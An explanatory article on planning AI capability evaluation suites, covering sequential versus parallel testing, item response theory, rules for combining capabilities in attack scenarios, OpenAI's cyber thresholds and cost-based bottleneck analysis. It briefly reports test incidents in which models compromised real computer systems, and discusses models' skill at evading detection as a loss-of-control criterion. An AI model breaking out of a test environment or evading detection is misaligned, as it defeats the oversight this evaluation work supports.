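# Planning AI evaluations that measure several capabilities: testing in sequence or in parallel

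## What it means to measure several parameters of one AI system

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do. Testers give the system tasks, such as answering questions, repairing a program or exploring a simulated computer network, and score the results. Developers use these tests when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it, and governments use them when deciding whether a model needs tighter control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability evaluations from impact evaluations, which measure what changes once people use a system in the real world. Its definition therefore excludes studies of uplift, the improvement in what people achieve with a model's help.

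Writers on AI evaluation do not agree on terms. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls one set of tasks an "evaluation" and all the sets that testers give a model a "testing run". A footnote adds that other people call one set a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines an "evaluation suite" as a set of evaluations assembled to inform one decision about risk. Twenty tests that a team runs because they were available are a testing run but not a suite, because nobody chose them to inform a decision. A suite that lacks a test needed for its decision is faulty, even if every test in it is sound.

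Each result in a suite depends on elicitation: the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Elicitation also includes the scaffold, the software that lets a model call tools and act in a loop. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a custom scaffold and more elicitation effort can substantially shift the same model's score on the same benchmark. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about a test configuration. The problem grows with the number of capabilities tested. If testers spend weeks on prompts for one capability and an afternoon on another, the gap between the two scores may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's strengths. Under NAAIMES, testers should tune their prompts on different items from the ones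 they report, so each capability needs separate sets of items for tuning and reporting.

### Why one decision takes several measurements

The main reason to measure several capabilities is that, as Gekker and colleagues observe, most threats require more than one, or at least offer several routes to the same damage. A model that is excellent at one part of an attack but useless at the rest may barely change the risk, and a test of that one part cannot reveal this.

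Even a narrow concern can involve several things to measure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. One relevant outcome is that the model gives technically sound information, which testers might measure with a biology benchmark. Another is that the information helps somebody plan, which they might measure by whether access to the model shortens the planning. Both measures are proxies, since nobody carries out the attack, and a model that scores well on one may not score well on the other.

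Arguments that a model is safe also need several measurements, because they depend on results from more than one test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer might argue that a model cannot make an attacker as capable as a more skilled one. The developer turns the feared capability into specific tasks, tests the model on them in several set-ups, and bases the conclusion on all the results together. Because success in even one set-up would undercut the argument, the developer also has to defend the choice of set-ups.

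Several tests in a suite may measure the same capability. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the evaluations in a suite overlap, because a strong model can fail a task for incidental reasons and a weak one can pass by luck. Five overlapping tests of one skill give a more reliable estimate of that skill but no information about any other. A suite for one decision usually needs both more tests of the same skill and tests of other skills, and both draw on the same budget.

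Official guidance has moved towards assessments with many parts. The US standards agency NIST, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), proposes an assessment like a decathlon, in which a set of "Events" and "Tools" produces data on several concepts of interest. NAAIMES asks testers to check whether what they want to measure has sub-components and, if so, to measure those separately or in a way that does not confuse them with the main target. The NAAIMES guidance does not specify how the separate measurements should relate to one another.

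### Where the question comes from

Irregular raised the question in 2024. It builds evaluations for governments and AI developers, and began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, identified it as the firm behind tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems. Those incidents arose from a flaw in the test environment and have no direct bearing on Irregular's advice about test design.

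The second part of Irregular's three-part *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* tells designers to plan the complexity of a suite deliberately. For example, they should decide whether evaluations should measure multiple parameters and whether to test the AI system on them "sequentially or in parallel". The answers should come from the decision process, the risk scenarios and the threat models. Gekker and three colleagues repeated the point in almost the same words in March 2025. All four worked at Pattern Labs (now Irregular), so the two texts count as one source.

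Neither text gives a method for choosing between testing in sequence and in parallel, or an example of a scenario that calls for either. The paper's worked example, about software developers inside critical infrastructure, ends once the thresholds are set, before anybody has arranged a test. In a footnote to the first part, Irregular grants that a single end-to-end evaluation is sometimes useful but leaves the matter to "a different discussion". Gekker and colleagues describe their paper as a practitioners' perspective and leave experimental validation to future work, so their principle is sensible professional advice, but neither text reports a test of it.

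Later work has not closed the gap. NAAIMES's guide does not cover building new evaluations or interpreting results, and it refers readers elsewhere for tests in which a model acts over many steps. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that assumptions about the attacker are routinely implicit or inconsistent, and proposes that testers state six attributes of the attacker in advance, including technical sophistication, money and time. If Zhang is right about current practice, many designers could not follow Irregular's advice because they have no written scenario to work from.

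### Four steps before any test design

What the two texts do provide is an order of work that ends just where the question of arrangement begins.

Designers first establish who will use the results, for what decision, and how. Gekker and colleagues ask whether the results will be the only basis for the decision, and whether experts will interpret them or an automatic rule will turn them into a verdict. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability lets a risky release through, while one that is too strict holds back a useful model and can leave the evaluation without credibility when a real danger appears.

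Designers then describe the harm at two levels of detail. A threat model is a class of possible harm, described by who acts, against what, and with what help from AI. In one of Irregular's examples, models might enable cybersecurity experts to build weapons that only states could build before. A risk scenario is a concrete instance, with the actor, target, period and circumstances fixed. For example, an expert with AI support writes malware on the scale of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and attacks a reactor out of personal resentment. The extra detail saves work because a government with no nuclear plants in its territory can drop that scenario and any tests needed only for it. Irregular concedes that a complete list of threat models is often not achievable, and recommends starting with minimal threat modelling and refining it as the suite develops.

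The critical capabilities come from the scenario and are the measurable skills that would make a real difference to what the actor can do. According to Gekker and colleagues, these are usually bottlenecks (steps that stop most attempts), the hardest parts of the work, or skills that let an actor operate on a much larger scale. A skill that the actor already has is not critical, even if the model performs it well.

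The last step before design is to set a threshold for each capability, meaning the level of that capability at which the decision changes. The threshold can be a test score, the number of flaws found from a known list, or a standard such as high-school level. Irregular says a threshold must be measurable without great difficulty and connect to the threat model, and experts who look at the results should mostly agree on whether the model has crossed it. The company considers agreement the most important condition, because a dispute during design does less harm than one after the results are in. For the same reason, it prefers capability thresholds to risk thresholds, which state how much danger is acceptable. The link from capability to danger is complicated, and Irregular wants disagreements about it settled before anyone builds a test.

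After doing all this, designers have a list of capabilities, each with a threshold. They still have to decide whether to test the capabilities in one task or several, and in what order.

### The word "parameter"

Gekker and colleagues use "parameter" in at least three senses, which makes their sentence about testing in sequence or in parallel easy to misread. Sometimes it means a setting of a test, such as a time limit, the format of the input or the presence of misleading details. In their advice on coverage, it means a feature that designers vary from task to task, such as the type of software flaw or the programming language. It means what is being measured only when they write of evaluations that "measure multiple parameters". Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a model's internal weights.

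A measured parameter is a capability or other property of an AI system for which an evaluation reports a separate result. For example, a test might give a system an hour to find the flaws in each of several programs, some written in one language and some in another. The time limit is a setting, and the language is a feature that varies between programs. If the testers publish only one overall score, the test has one measured parameter, the skill of finding flaws.

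### Three choices inside "sequentially or in parallel"

The phrase sounds like a single switch, but it covers three decisions.

One meaning of testing in sequence or in parallel concerns the structure of the tasks. In a chained test, the model can reach later steps only by completing the earlier ones. In separate tests, each task measures one capability and starts from its own fixed state. Gekker and colleagues probably meant mainly this, since their sentence appears in a paragraph on the complexity of evaluations.

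Tasks can share a session or each run in a fresh one. A model works from its context, the text available to it. Whatever the tasks require, the context in a shared session still includes the previous tasks and the model's own answers when a new task begins, while a fresh session starts without them.

The testers alone decide the schedule. They can work in stages, using earlier results to choose the next tests, or concurrently, running every test whatever the others show. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of developers' practice, describes a sequence in this sense. A model is first compared with older models, then tested on suspected bottlenecks, then put through simulations of large parts of an attack, moving on only if the cheaper assessment has failed to settle the matter. The report adds that in practice evaluations may run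 in parallel or iteratively. Gekker and colleagues also mention suites that change in response to a model's performance, but they list these separately and do not connect them with the phrase.

A programme is concurrent here if no test's result can change the plan for another, even if the tests run at different times. For example, a team could run one test on Monday and another on Tuesday, as long as Monday's result could not change Tuesday's plan. Running both at once on two machines would only save a day.

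An example shows how the three differ. Testers want to measure two capabilities of one model: finding a fault in a program and repairing a fault. They have ten small programs and ten large ones, each with one fault.

| Choice | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Task structure | Chained: the model must repair the fault using its own finding | Separate: the testers point out the fault before the repair, whatever the model found |
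| Session | Shared: the model's search is still in its context when the repair begins | Fresh: the repair begins with only the program and a note on where the fault lies |
| Schedule | Staged: the large programs follow only if the model does well on the small ones | Concurrent: the model gets all twenty programs |

Every combination is possible, which makes eight plans. The least obvious is a chain across fresh sessions, where the testers copy the model's own note on where the fault lies into a new session. The repair still depends on the search, because a wrong note sends the model to the wrong line, but the model can no longer see how it searched. If the testers replace that note with a correct one, the tests become separate and the session stays fresh. They could also supply the correct note in the original conversation, which would make the tests separate in a shared session, where the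 model could still draw on what it had learned about the program while searching. In any of these arrangements, the testers can hold back the large programs or run them regardless.

The choices affect the results in different ways. Suppose the model finds the fault in four of the ten small programs. A chained plan gives repair a fair test on only those four, while a separate plan does so on all ten. Clearing the context doesn't change either number, though it may change how well the model repairs the programs. If the testers stop because four out of ten looks poor, they learn nothing about either capability on the large programs, however they set up the tasks and sessions.

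## Deciding what counts as a separate parameter

Suppose a suite has to test how well a model finds software vulnerabilities, the faults in a program that an attacker can exploit. A designer could treat this as one capability and report one score, or report a separate score for each type of vulnerability, such as errors in how a program handles memory or gaps in how a website checks who is logged in. Irregular uses vulnerability discovery as its example of a capability whose breadth is debatable.

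Its practical answer is to choose a width that testers can evaluate efficiently and that fits the decision. The company considers this largely a matter of "definitions and semantics". A specialist in measurement would instead look at data, and would treat two capabilities as separate if models vary in them independently, so that a model's score on one leaves real doubt about its score on the other. If every model that was good at finding memory errors was equally good at finding login gaps, a second score would add no information.

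The two answers can conflict. Suppose model A finds eight of ten memory errors and two of ten login gaps, while model B does the reverse. Both score 10 out of 20 on a combined test, which hides a large difference, so by the measurement answer these are two parameters. But if the decision concerns an attack on industrial equipment that has no web login, the login score is useless, even if it is independent of the memory score. A separate measurement is worthwhile when the two scores could plausibly differ and the difference would change the decision.

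Splitting also makes each estimate less precise if the total number of items stays the same. If a model can solve half of all such problems, a test with 100 items estimates that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Dividing those items equally among ten types of vulnerability raises the standard error for each type to about 16 points. Irregular describes the same trade-off for whole suites, which can test every category of memory exploit or include a few tests from each of several areas.

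### Sub-components and construct validity

In psychology, a construct is what a test is meant to measure, and the test has construct validity if its scores reflect that construct. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that AI researchers often treat a score on a mathematics benchmark as mathematical ability itself, without checking whether the benchmark has construct validity.

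The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES recommends that testers define the construct precisely before they run anything, state what the definition leaves out, and explain why the chosen tasks fit it. It also advises measuring sub-components separately or keeping them from confounding the target. Suppose a test of finding faults requires the model to start each program with an unfamiliar tool. A model that fails may be bad at finding faults or bad at using the tool. Testers can score tool use separately, or they can remove it from the test by giving the model a program that is already running. Removing it takes less work and is enough if the attacker in the scenario could start the program without help. If the attacker would need the model for that too, tool use belongs among the measured parameters.

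The guide's advice on objectives includes no test for deciding whether two sub-components are distinct enough to separate, and the boundary can be awkward to draw. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* leaves some general skills off its list of cyber capabilities because they are not unique to cybersecurity, even though weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back on cyber tasks. The company still monitors those skills during its evaluations. Otherwise, testers could mistake a general weakness for a lack of cyber skill, and a later model without that weakness could improve suddenly on every cyber test.

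### How a mixed task hides a missing ability

Item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, makes this problem exact. It uses right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how difficult each item is. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, apply it to language models. In the simple version, a model has one number for ability, and an item has one number for difficulty and another, called discrimination, for how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

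z = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, z is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. A z of 1 gives 73% and a z of −1 gives 27%.

Multidimensional item response theory replaces the single ability with a vector (a list) of abilities. Each item has a matching vector of loadings, which measure how much the item depends on each ability. To get the chance of success, the model multiplies each ability by its loading, adds up the products, and uses the total in place of "ability" in the first line.

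For example, two abilities that help a model find faults are tracing code step by step and knowing how a widely used software library behaves. The program in task 1 uses no library, so the task's loadings are 1 for tracing and 0 for library knowledge. The program in task 2 misuses the library, and a model could notice this either by tracing the code or by knowing the library, so both loadings are 0.5. Both tasks have a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.

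| Model | Tracing | Library knowledge | Chance on task 1 | Chance on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 3 | 27% | 50% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

Task 2 alone can't distinguish the three models. Any two ability values that add up to 4 produce the same 50%, and a hundred more items with the same loadings would only estimate that 50% more precisely. Adding task 1 distinguishes them. Model B's 27% on that task implies a tracing ability of 1, so its library knowledge must be 3. The mixed task is therefore still useful if the suite also contains a task that isolates one of the abilities. More generally, a suite needs at least as many patterns of loadings as it has abilities to estimate, and no pattern can be a weighted sum of the others.

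The formula adds abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another, which is not true of every task. It also treats the loadings as known, but researchers usually have to estimate them from the results of many models, and the resulting dimensions have no names.

### Rating tasks on 18 scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object that dimensions found in this way are hard to interpret and change whenever somebody adds models or benchmarks. They instead define the dimensions first, using 18 rubrics that each rate how much of one thing a task demands, from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person, since both can make an item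 harder without requiring more skill. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed ratings of five people.

The researchers then gave the items to 15 language models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For each level, they used only items on which no other demand was higher. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. That percentage would drop if testers added harder items, but the ability estimate should barely change. The estimate also doesn't depend on how other models performed.

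The restriction on items is a compromise, because very few items require only one capability. An item at level 4 for natural science may also be at level 4 for logical reasoning, and a model that fails it could lack either capability, as with task 2 above.

The ratings revealed problems with construct validity in several benchmarks. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable competence on almost every other scale. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version of the study published in *Nature*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

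Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict success by training a separate statistical predictor for each model, using only the 19 ratings of each item. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. On new items from familiar tasks, the predictors averaged 0.84, the same as a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. On new tasks, the predictors averaged 0.81 and the fine-tuned model 0.79. On new benchmarks, the predictors averaged 0.75, while the fine-tuned model fell much further.

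The ratings had a clearer advantage in calibration, or how closely predicted chances match actual success rates. On new tasks, their average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned model. *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, also calls the gain in calibration substantial and the gain in AUROC marginal.

Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. The closest figures in the 2025 paper are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, which fell to 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. An AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. GPT-4o succeeded on 71% of the items, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

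Good predictions do not establish that models have 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set. They also report that most correlations between scales were low or moderate, but these are correlations between the demands of tasks. An item can require a lot of reasoning and little knowledge even if models that reason well also tend to know a lot.

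The models' ability profiles are better evidence on that point. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Training models to reason step by step before answering improved their logic, quantitative reasoning and ability to pick out relevant information, even in small models that knew comparatively little. Developers can therefore improve one group of abilities without improving the other to match, which is a good reason to measure knowledge and reasoning separately. The evidence is thinner for some other scales. For example, understanding other minds also seemed to improve with step-by-step reasoning, but only about 300 items tested it.

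Later researchers have extended the scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties difficulty levels to estimated success rates for the world's population, which would let testers express a threshold relative to human performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses propensities, the ways a model tends to behave, which a suite can also measure as parameters.

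### Does one general factor explain most scores?

Most of this detail may be unnecessary if a model that is good at one thing is usually good at everything. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, separates the variation that tasks share from the variation specific to each task. If one factor accounts for nearly all the differences between models, a single score is enough for many purposes.

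The sceptic has strong evidence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied a closely related method to 19 models and five benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90%. Krakauer notes that the usual figure in human intelligence testing is 40–60%.

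Part of that dominance comes from the choice of models. Samples like Krakauer's run from weak old models to strong new ones, and the new ones are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%. It was 64% among models from late 2024 and 2025, but that group contained only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change.

Size has a similar effect, because larger models do better on most tasks. Kearns analysed results on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. Adjusting for model size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. A standard factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and assumes a logistic link between ability and score, produced three factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes the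 dominant factor to be largely a stand-in for size. However, an analysis with the logistic link but without size gave almost the same split, so the link probably accounts for most of the difference from the standard analysis. How general a model's ability looks therefore depends partly on the choice of statistical method.

After Krakauer removed the general component, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with code writing. Correlations between these two pairs were strongly negative, which Krakauer reads as a sign of specialisation beneath the general ability. The negative values deserve caution because, when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general component, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairing is more convincing because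 it also appears when Krakauer removes only the trend over time. Arithmetic and code writing then correlate at 0.90, but arithmetic and graduate-level science at only 0.47.

Krumdick and colleagues tested the sceptic's claim by trying to predict how models would score on tasks they had not attempted. They used the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. Predictions based on one general ability and three others were more accurate than predictions based on a single ability. When the researchers chose each item based on the model's earlier answers, 16 items were enough to predict scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points.

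This result gives both sides some support. If 16 items can predict 112 scores that well, the tasks must overlap heavily. But the extra abilities did improve the predictions, and the main analysis excluded models trained to reason step by step, whose profiles Zhou and colleagues found uneven. The error on the one task that matters to a decision could also be much larger than the 7-point average.

Two highly correlated tests can still disagree about which models pass a threshold. The average correlation between Krakauer's benchmarks was 0.82. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and each threshold sits at the median, about 19% of models would pass one test and fail the other. At 0.71, the average after Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure is about 25%. An error rate that high would be serious when deciding whether a model is dangerous. Although a general score is a good guide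 to which models are stronger overall, it is a poor substitute for testing a critical capability directly.

These studies mainly used benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning, so they don't show whether types of vulnerability form separate capabilities. A designer can begin by labelling each item in a vulnerability discovery test by type, which takes little work. If several models have taken the test and their scores on two types consistently rise and fall together, one score can cover both. If the risk scenario depends on a single type, such as memory errors in industrial equipment, the test needs a separate threshold for that type and enough items to measure it from the start.

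## How a risk scenario combines capabilities

How dangerous a model is depends partly on how its capabilities work together in a given attack, so a threshold for each capability is not enough to assess the danger. One model can therefore be more dangerous than another in one scenario and less dangerous in a different one.

In a hypothetical example, model A succeeds in 90% of its attempts to exploit software (turning a flaw in a program into access to a computer) but only 20% of its attempts at social engineering (deceiving people into giving up access or information). Model B succeeds in half of its attempts at each.

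### Three rules for combining capabilities

Suppose an attacker with neither skill has to deceive an employee to get into a company's network and then exploit a program inside it. The attack needs both capabilities. If success at one has no bearing on success at the other, the chance of harm is the product of the separate chances:

chance of harm = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of success at one capability, and n is the number of capabilities. Model A gives the attacker a 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, chance of success. Model B gives the attacker a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance, so it is more dangerous.

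At another company, the attacker can get in by either route and has time to try both. The attack now fails only if both attempts fail:

chance of harm = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Model A's chance is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 92%, and model B's is 75%. Model A is now more dangerous because one strong capability is enough.

Sometimes strength in one capability makes up for weakness in another. Imagine a criminal group that has both skills but too few people, and uses a model to save labour. An hour saved on software is worth as much as an hour saved on deception, so the savings add up:

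share of labour saved = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each weight w is the share of the group's labour that goes into one kind of work, and the weights add up to 1. For simplicity, suppose a model's success rate at each kind of work equals the share of that work it takes over. If social engineering makes up 70% of the labour, model A saves 41% of the total and model B saves 50%. If software makes up 70%, model A saves 69% and model B still saves 50%. The two models save the same amount when software makes up about 43% of the labour.

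| How the capabilities combine | Model A | Model B | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack needs both | 18% | 25% | B |
| Either one is enough | 92% | 75% | A |
| They add up, mostly social engineering | 41% | 50% | B |
| They add up, mostly software | 69% | 50% | A |

The rule also determines which improvements matter. When an attack needs every capability, raising one capability's chance of success from p to 1 multiplies the overall chance by 1/p. Perfect social engineering would make model A five times as likely to cause harm in the first scenario, while perfect exploitation would make it only 11% more likely. When either route is enough, doubling model A's chance of success at social engineering, its weaker route, raises the chance of harm only from 92% to 94%.

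The attacker's own skills can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the attack needs both capabilities, and the attacker can already deceive employees 90% of the time but exploit software only 10% of the time. This attacker succeeds in 9% of attacks alone, 81% with model A doing the software work, and 45% with model B doing it. Model A is less dangerous than model B when the attacker has no skills, but more dangerous here because it is better at exploiting software, the skill this attacker lacks.

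The first two formulas assume that the capabilities are independent, which they may not be. Model B's 50% success rate on each could come from succeeding at both against the same careless half of companies, in which case an attack that needs both would succeed half the time instead of a quarter. It could also come from succeeding at one against half of the companies and at the other only against the rest, in which case the attack would never succeed. The exact formula for two steps multiplies the chance of the first by the chance of the second *given that the first has succeeded*, and measuring the two success rates separately does not provide that second number.

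### "Or" and "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's thresholds

Developers write rules of this kind into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

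In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. Either is enough, but each requires several capabilities together. A whole operation fails if any essential step fails, and a model that discovers vulnerabilities but can't exploit them doesn't meet the second alternative. OpenAI introduces these alternatives with the word "including", so there may be others.

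The Critical threshold has the same form. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement also uses "OR", but its two alternatives are signs of a single capability: an AI researcher of superhuman ability, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the usual time.

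If either of two capabilities is enough to meet a threshold, a positive result on one confirms that the model meets it. Ruling the threshold out takes negative results on both, which leaves more chances for error. If the threshold requires both capabilities together, a clear failure on one is enough to rule it out.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra, a model it had not yet released, followed this pattern. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. The evidence it published mostly concerns the first alternative. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of developing exploits from known flaws. On a newer set of 20 serious flaws in browser software, it found and used two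 that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. None of these tests required Astra to plan a new kind of attack from a broad goal, and none had to, because the threshold's alternatives are joined by "or". Whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement.

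The same framework caused a public dispute over whether one capability is enough to require certain safeguards or whether two must be present together. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. This was the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. For models with High cyber capability, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch. OpenAI answered that a model needs them only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without human help. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted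 that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

The framework's wording gives some support to each side. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the description of the risk from High cyber capability, but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition and mentions only large-scale internal deployment. A separate table on autonomy fits OpenAI's reading, because it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is also High or Critical in one of the three main areas. On the Midas Project's reading, a High cyber result is enough and nobody needs to measure autonomy for this decision, whereas on OpenAI's reading the autonomy result can decide the matter by itself.

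This reliance on autonomy is awkward because the framework sets no threshold for it. OpenAI defines autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. It lists autonomy as a research category, which means that work on threat models and measurement is still under way. The blogger thezvi objects strongly to autonomy's move to this category in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and argues that it belongs among the main categories. The definition also overlaps with the cyber threshold. A model that automates whole operations against hardened targets seems to have long-range autonomy already, so OpenAI's extra condition makes a difference mainly for models that reach High by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

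OpenAI has kept these alternatives since 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, repeats both pairs of cyber alternatives almost word for word, as Tiers 2 and 3 of a three-tier scale. Neither tier adds autonomy as a condition. For loss of control, however, Tier 2 requires both expert-level work on long, complex tasks and reliable evasion of detection. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to develop the Preparedness Framework further, but two weeks later it still judged Astra by the 2025 alternatives.

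### Finding bottlenecks by cost

When an attack needs every step, one way to look for danger is to find the bottleneck, the step that stops most attempts. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) instead identified bottlenecks by how much time, expertise and money each phase takes. They reasoned that advanced attacks have been rare because they require so much of all three, and that AI is most dangerous where it greatly reduces what a demanding phase requires.

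The Google DeepMind team began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's wider records of cyber incidents. From these they chose seven common attack patterns, including phishing, malware, denial of service and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They divided each pattern into the same seven phases, from gathering information to theft or damage.

The researchers estimated the cost of each phase by asking ten security experts at Google about 13 high-impact attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet and the WannaCry ransomware. The experts estimated how many days each phase would take a Google security specialist of median skill without AI tools, and what the attacker would have to buy. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

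| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious software | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain access | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3.2% | $8,300 |
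| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Weaponization and reconnaissance were the most common bottlenecks. The $525,000 figure for the last phase comes almost entirely from one attack, the 2020 compromise of the software company SolarWinds. Without it, the average drops to $16,500 and the share to 11%.

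The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its stages, so this analysis uses a weighted sum, with each stage's share of the cost as its weight. A model that halved the cost of weaponization would make an average attack about 18% cheaper, while one that did all the installation work would save only 3%.

The researchers then selected 50 of Irregular's private challenges to test skills that matter at the bottlenecks. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, and allowed it 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% at malware development, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities.

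Weighting these scores by cost changes their ranking. Rodriguez and colleagues link operational security mainly to installation and to command and control, which together make up about 10% of the cost of an average attack. Malware development belongs largely to weaponization, which makes up 36%. Multiplying each score by its share of the cost gives about 4% for operational security (40% of 10%) and about 11% for malware development (30% of 36%). These figures are not estimates of savings, because a model can solve a test challenge without replacing the equivalent share of an expert's working time. The researchers planned to calculate a "cost differential score" for each model, but their published results are success rates and a chart of potential savings by phase.

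The bottleneck in an attack can also depend on whether its steps are compared by time or by chance of success. Suppose an attack has three steps, which take 90 days, nine days and one day, and succeed 95%, 90% and 10% of the time. By time, the 90-day step is the bottleneck and the one-day step is negligible. But the attack as a whole succeeds only 8.6% of the time, and a model that perfected the one-day step would raise this to 85.5%. If the attacker carries out all three steps on every attempt, the expected work per successful attack would fall from about 1,170 days to 117. An analysis that leaves out failed attempts would miss this reduction, because each attempt would still take 100 days.

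The 13 case studies are open to this error because the researchers chose them for their impact. Attacks that collapsed at the first obstacle never became famous, so the survey records what successful attackers spent but little about where unsuccessful ones gave up. The risk-management group SaferAI prefers likelihood to cost for identifying bottlenecks, and suggests that likelihood may apply to more types of risk (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). In its cyber models, SaferAI tries to estimate likelihood directly.

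### SaferAI's nine risk models

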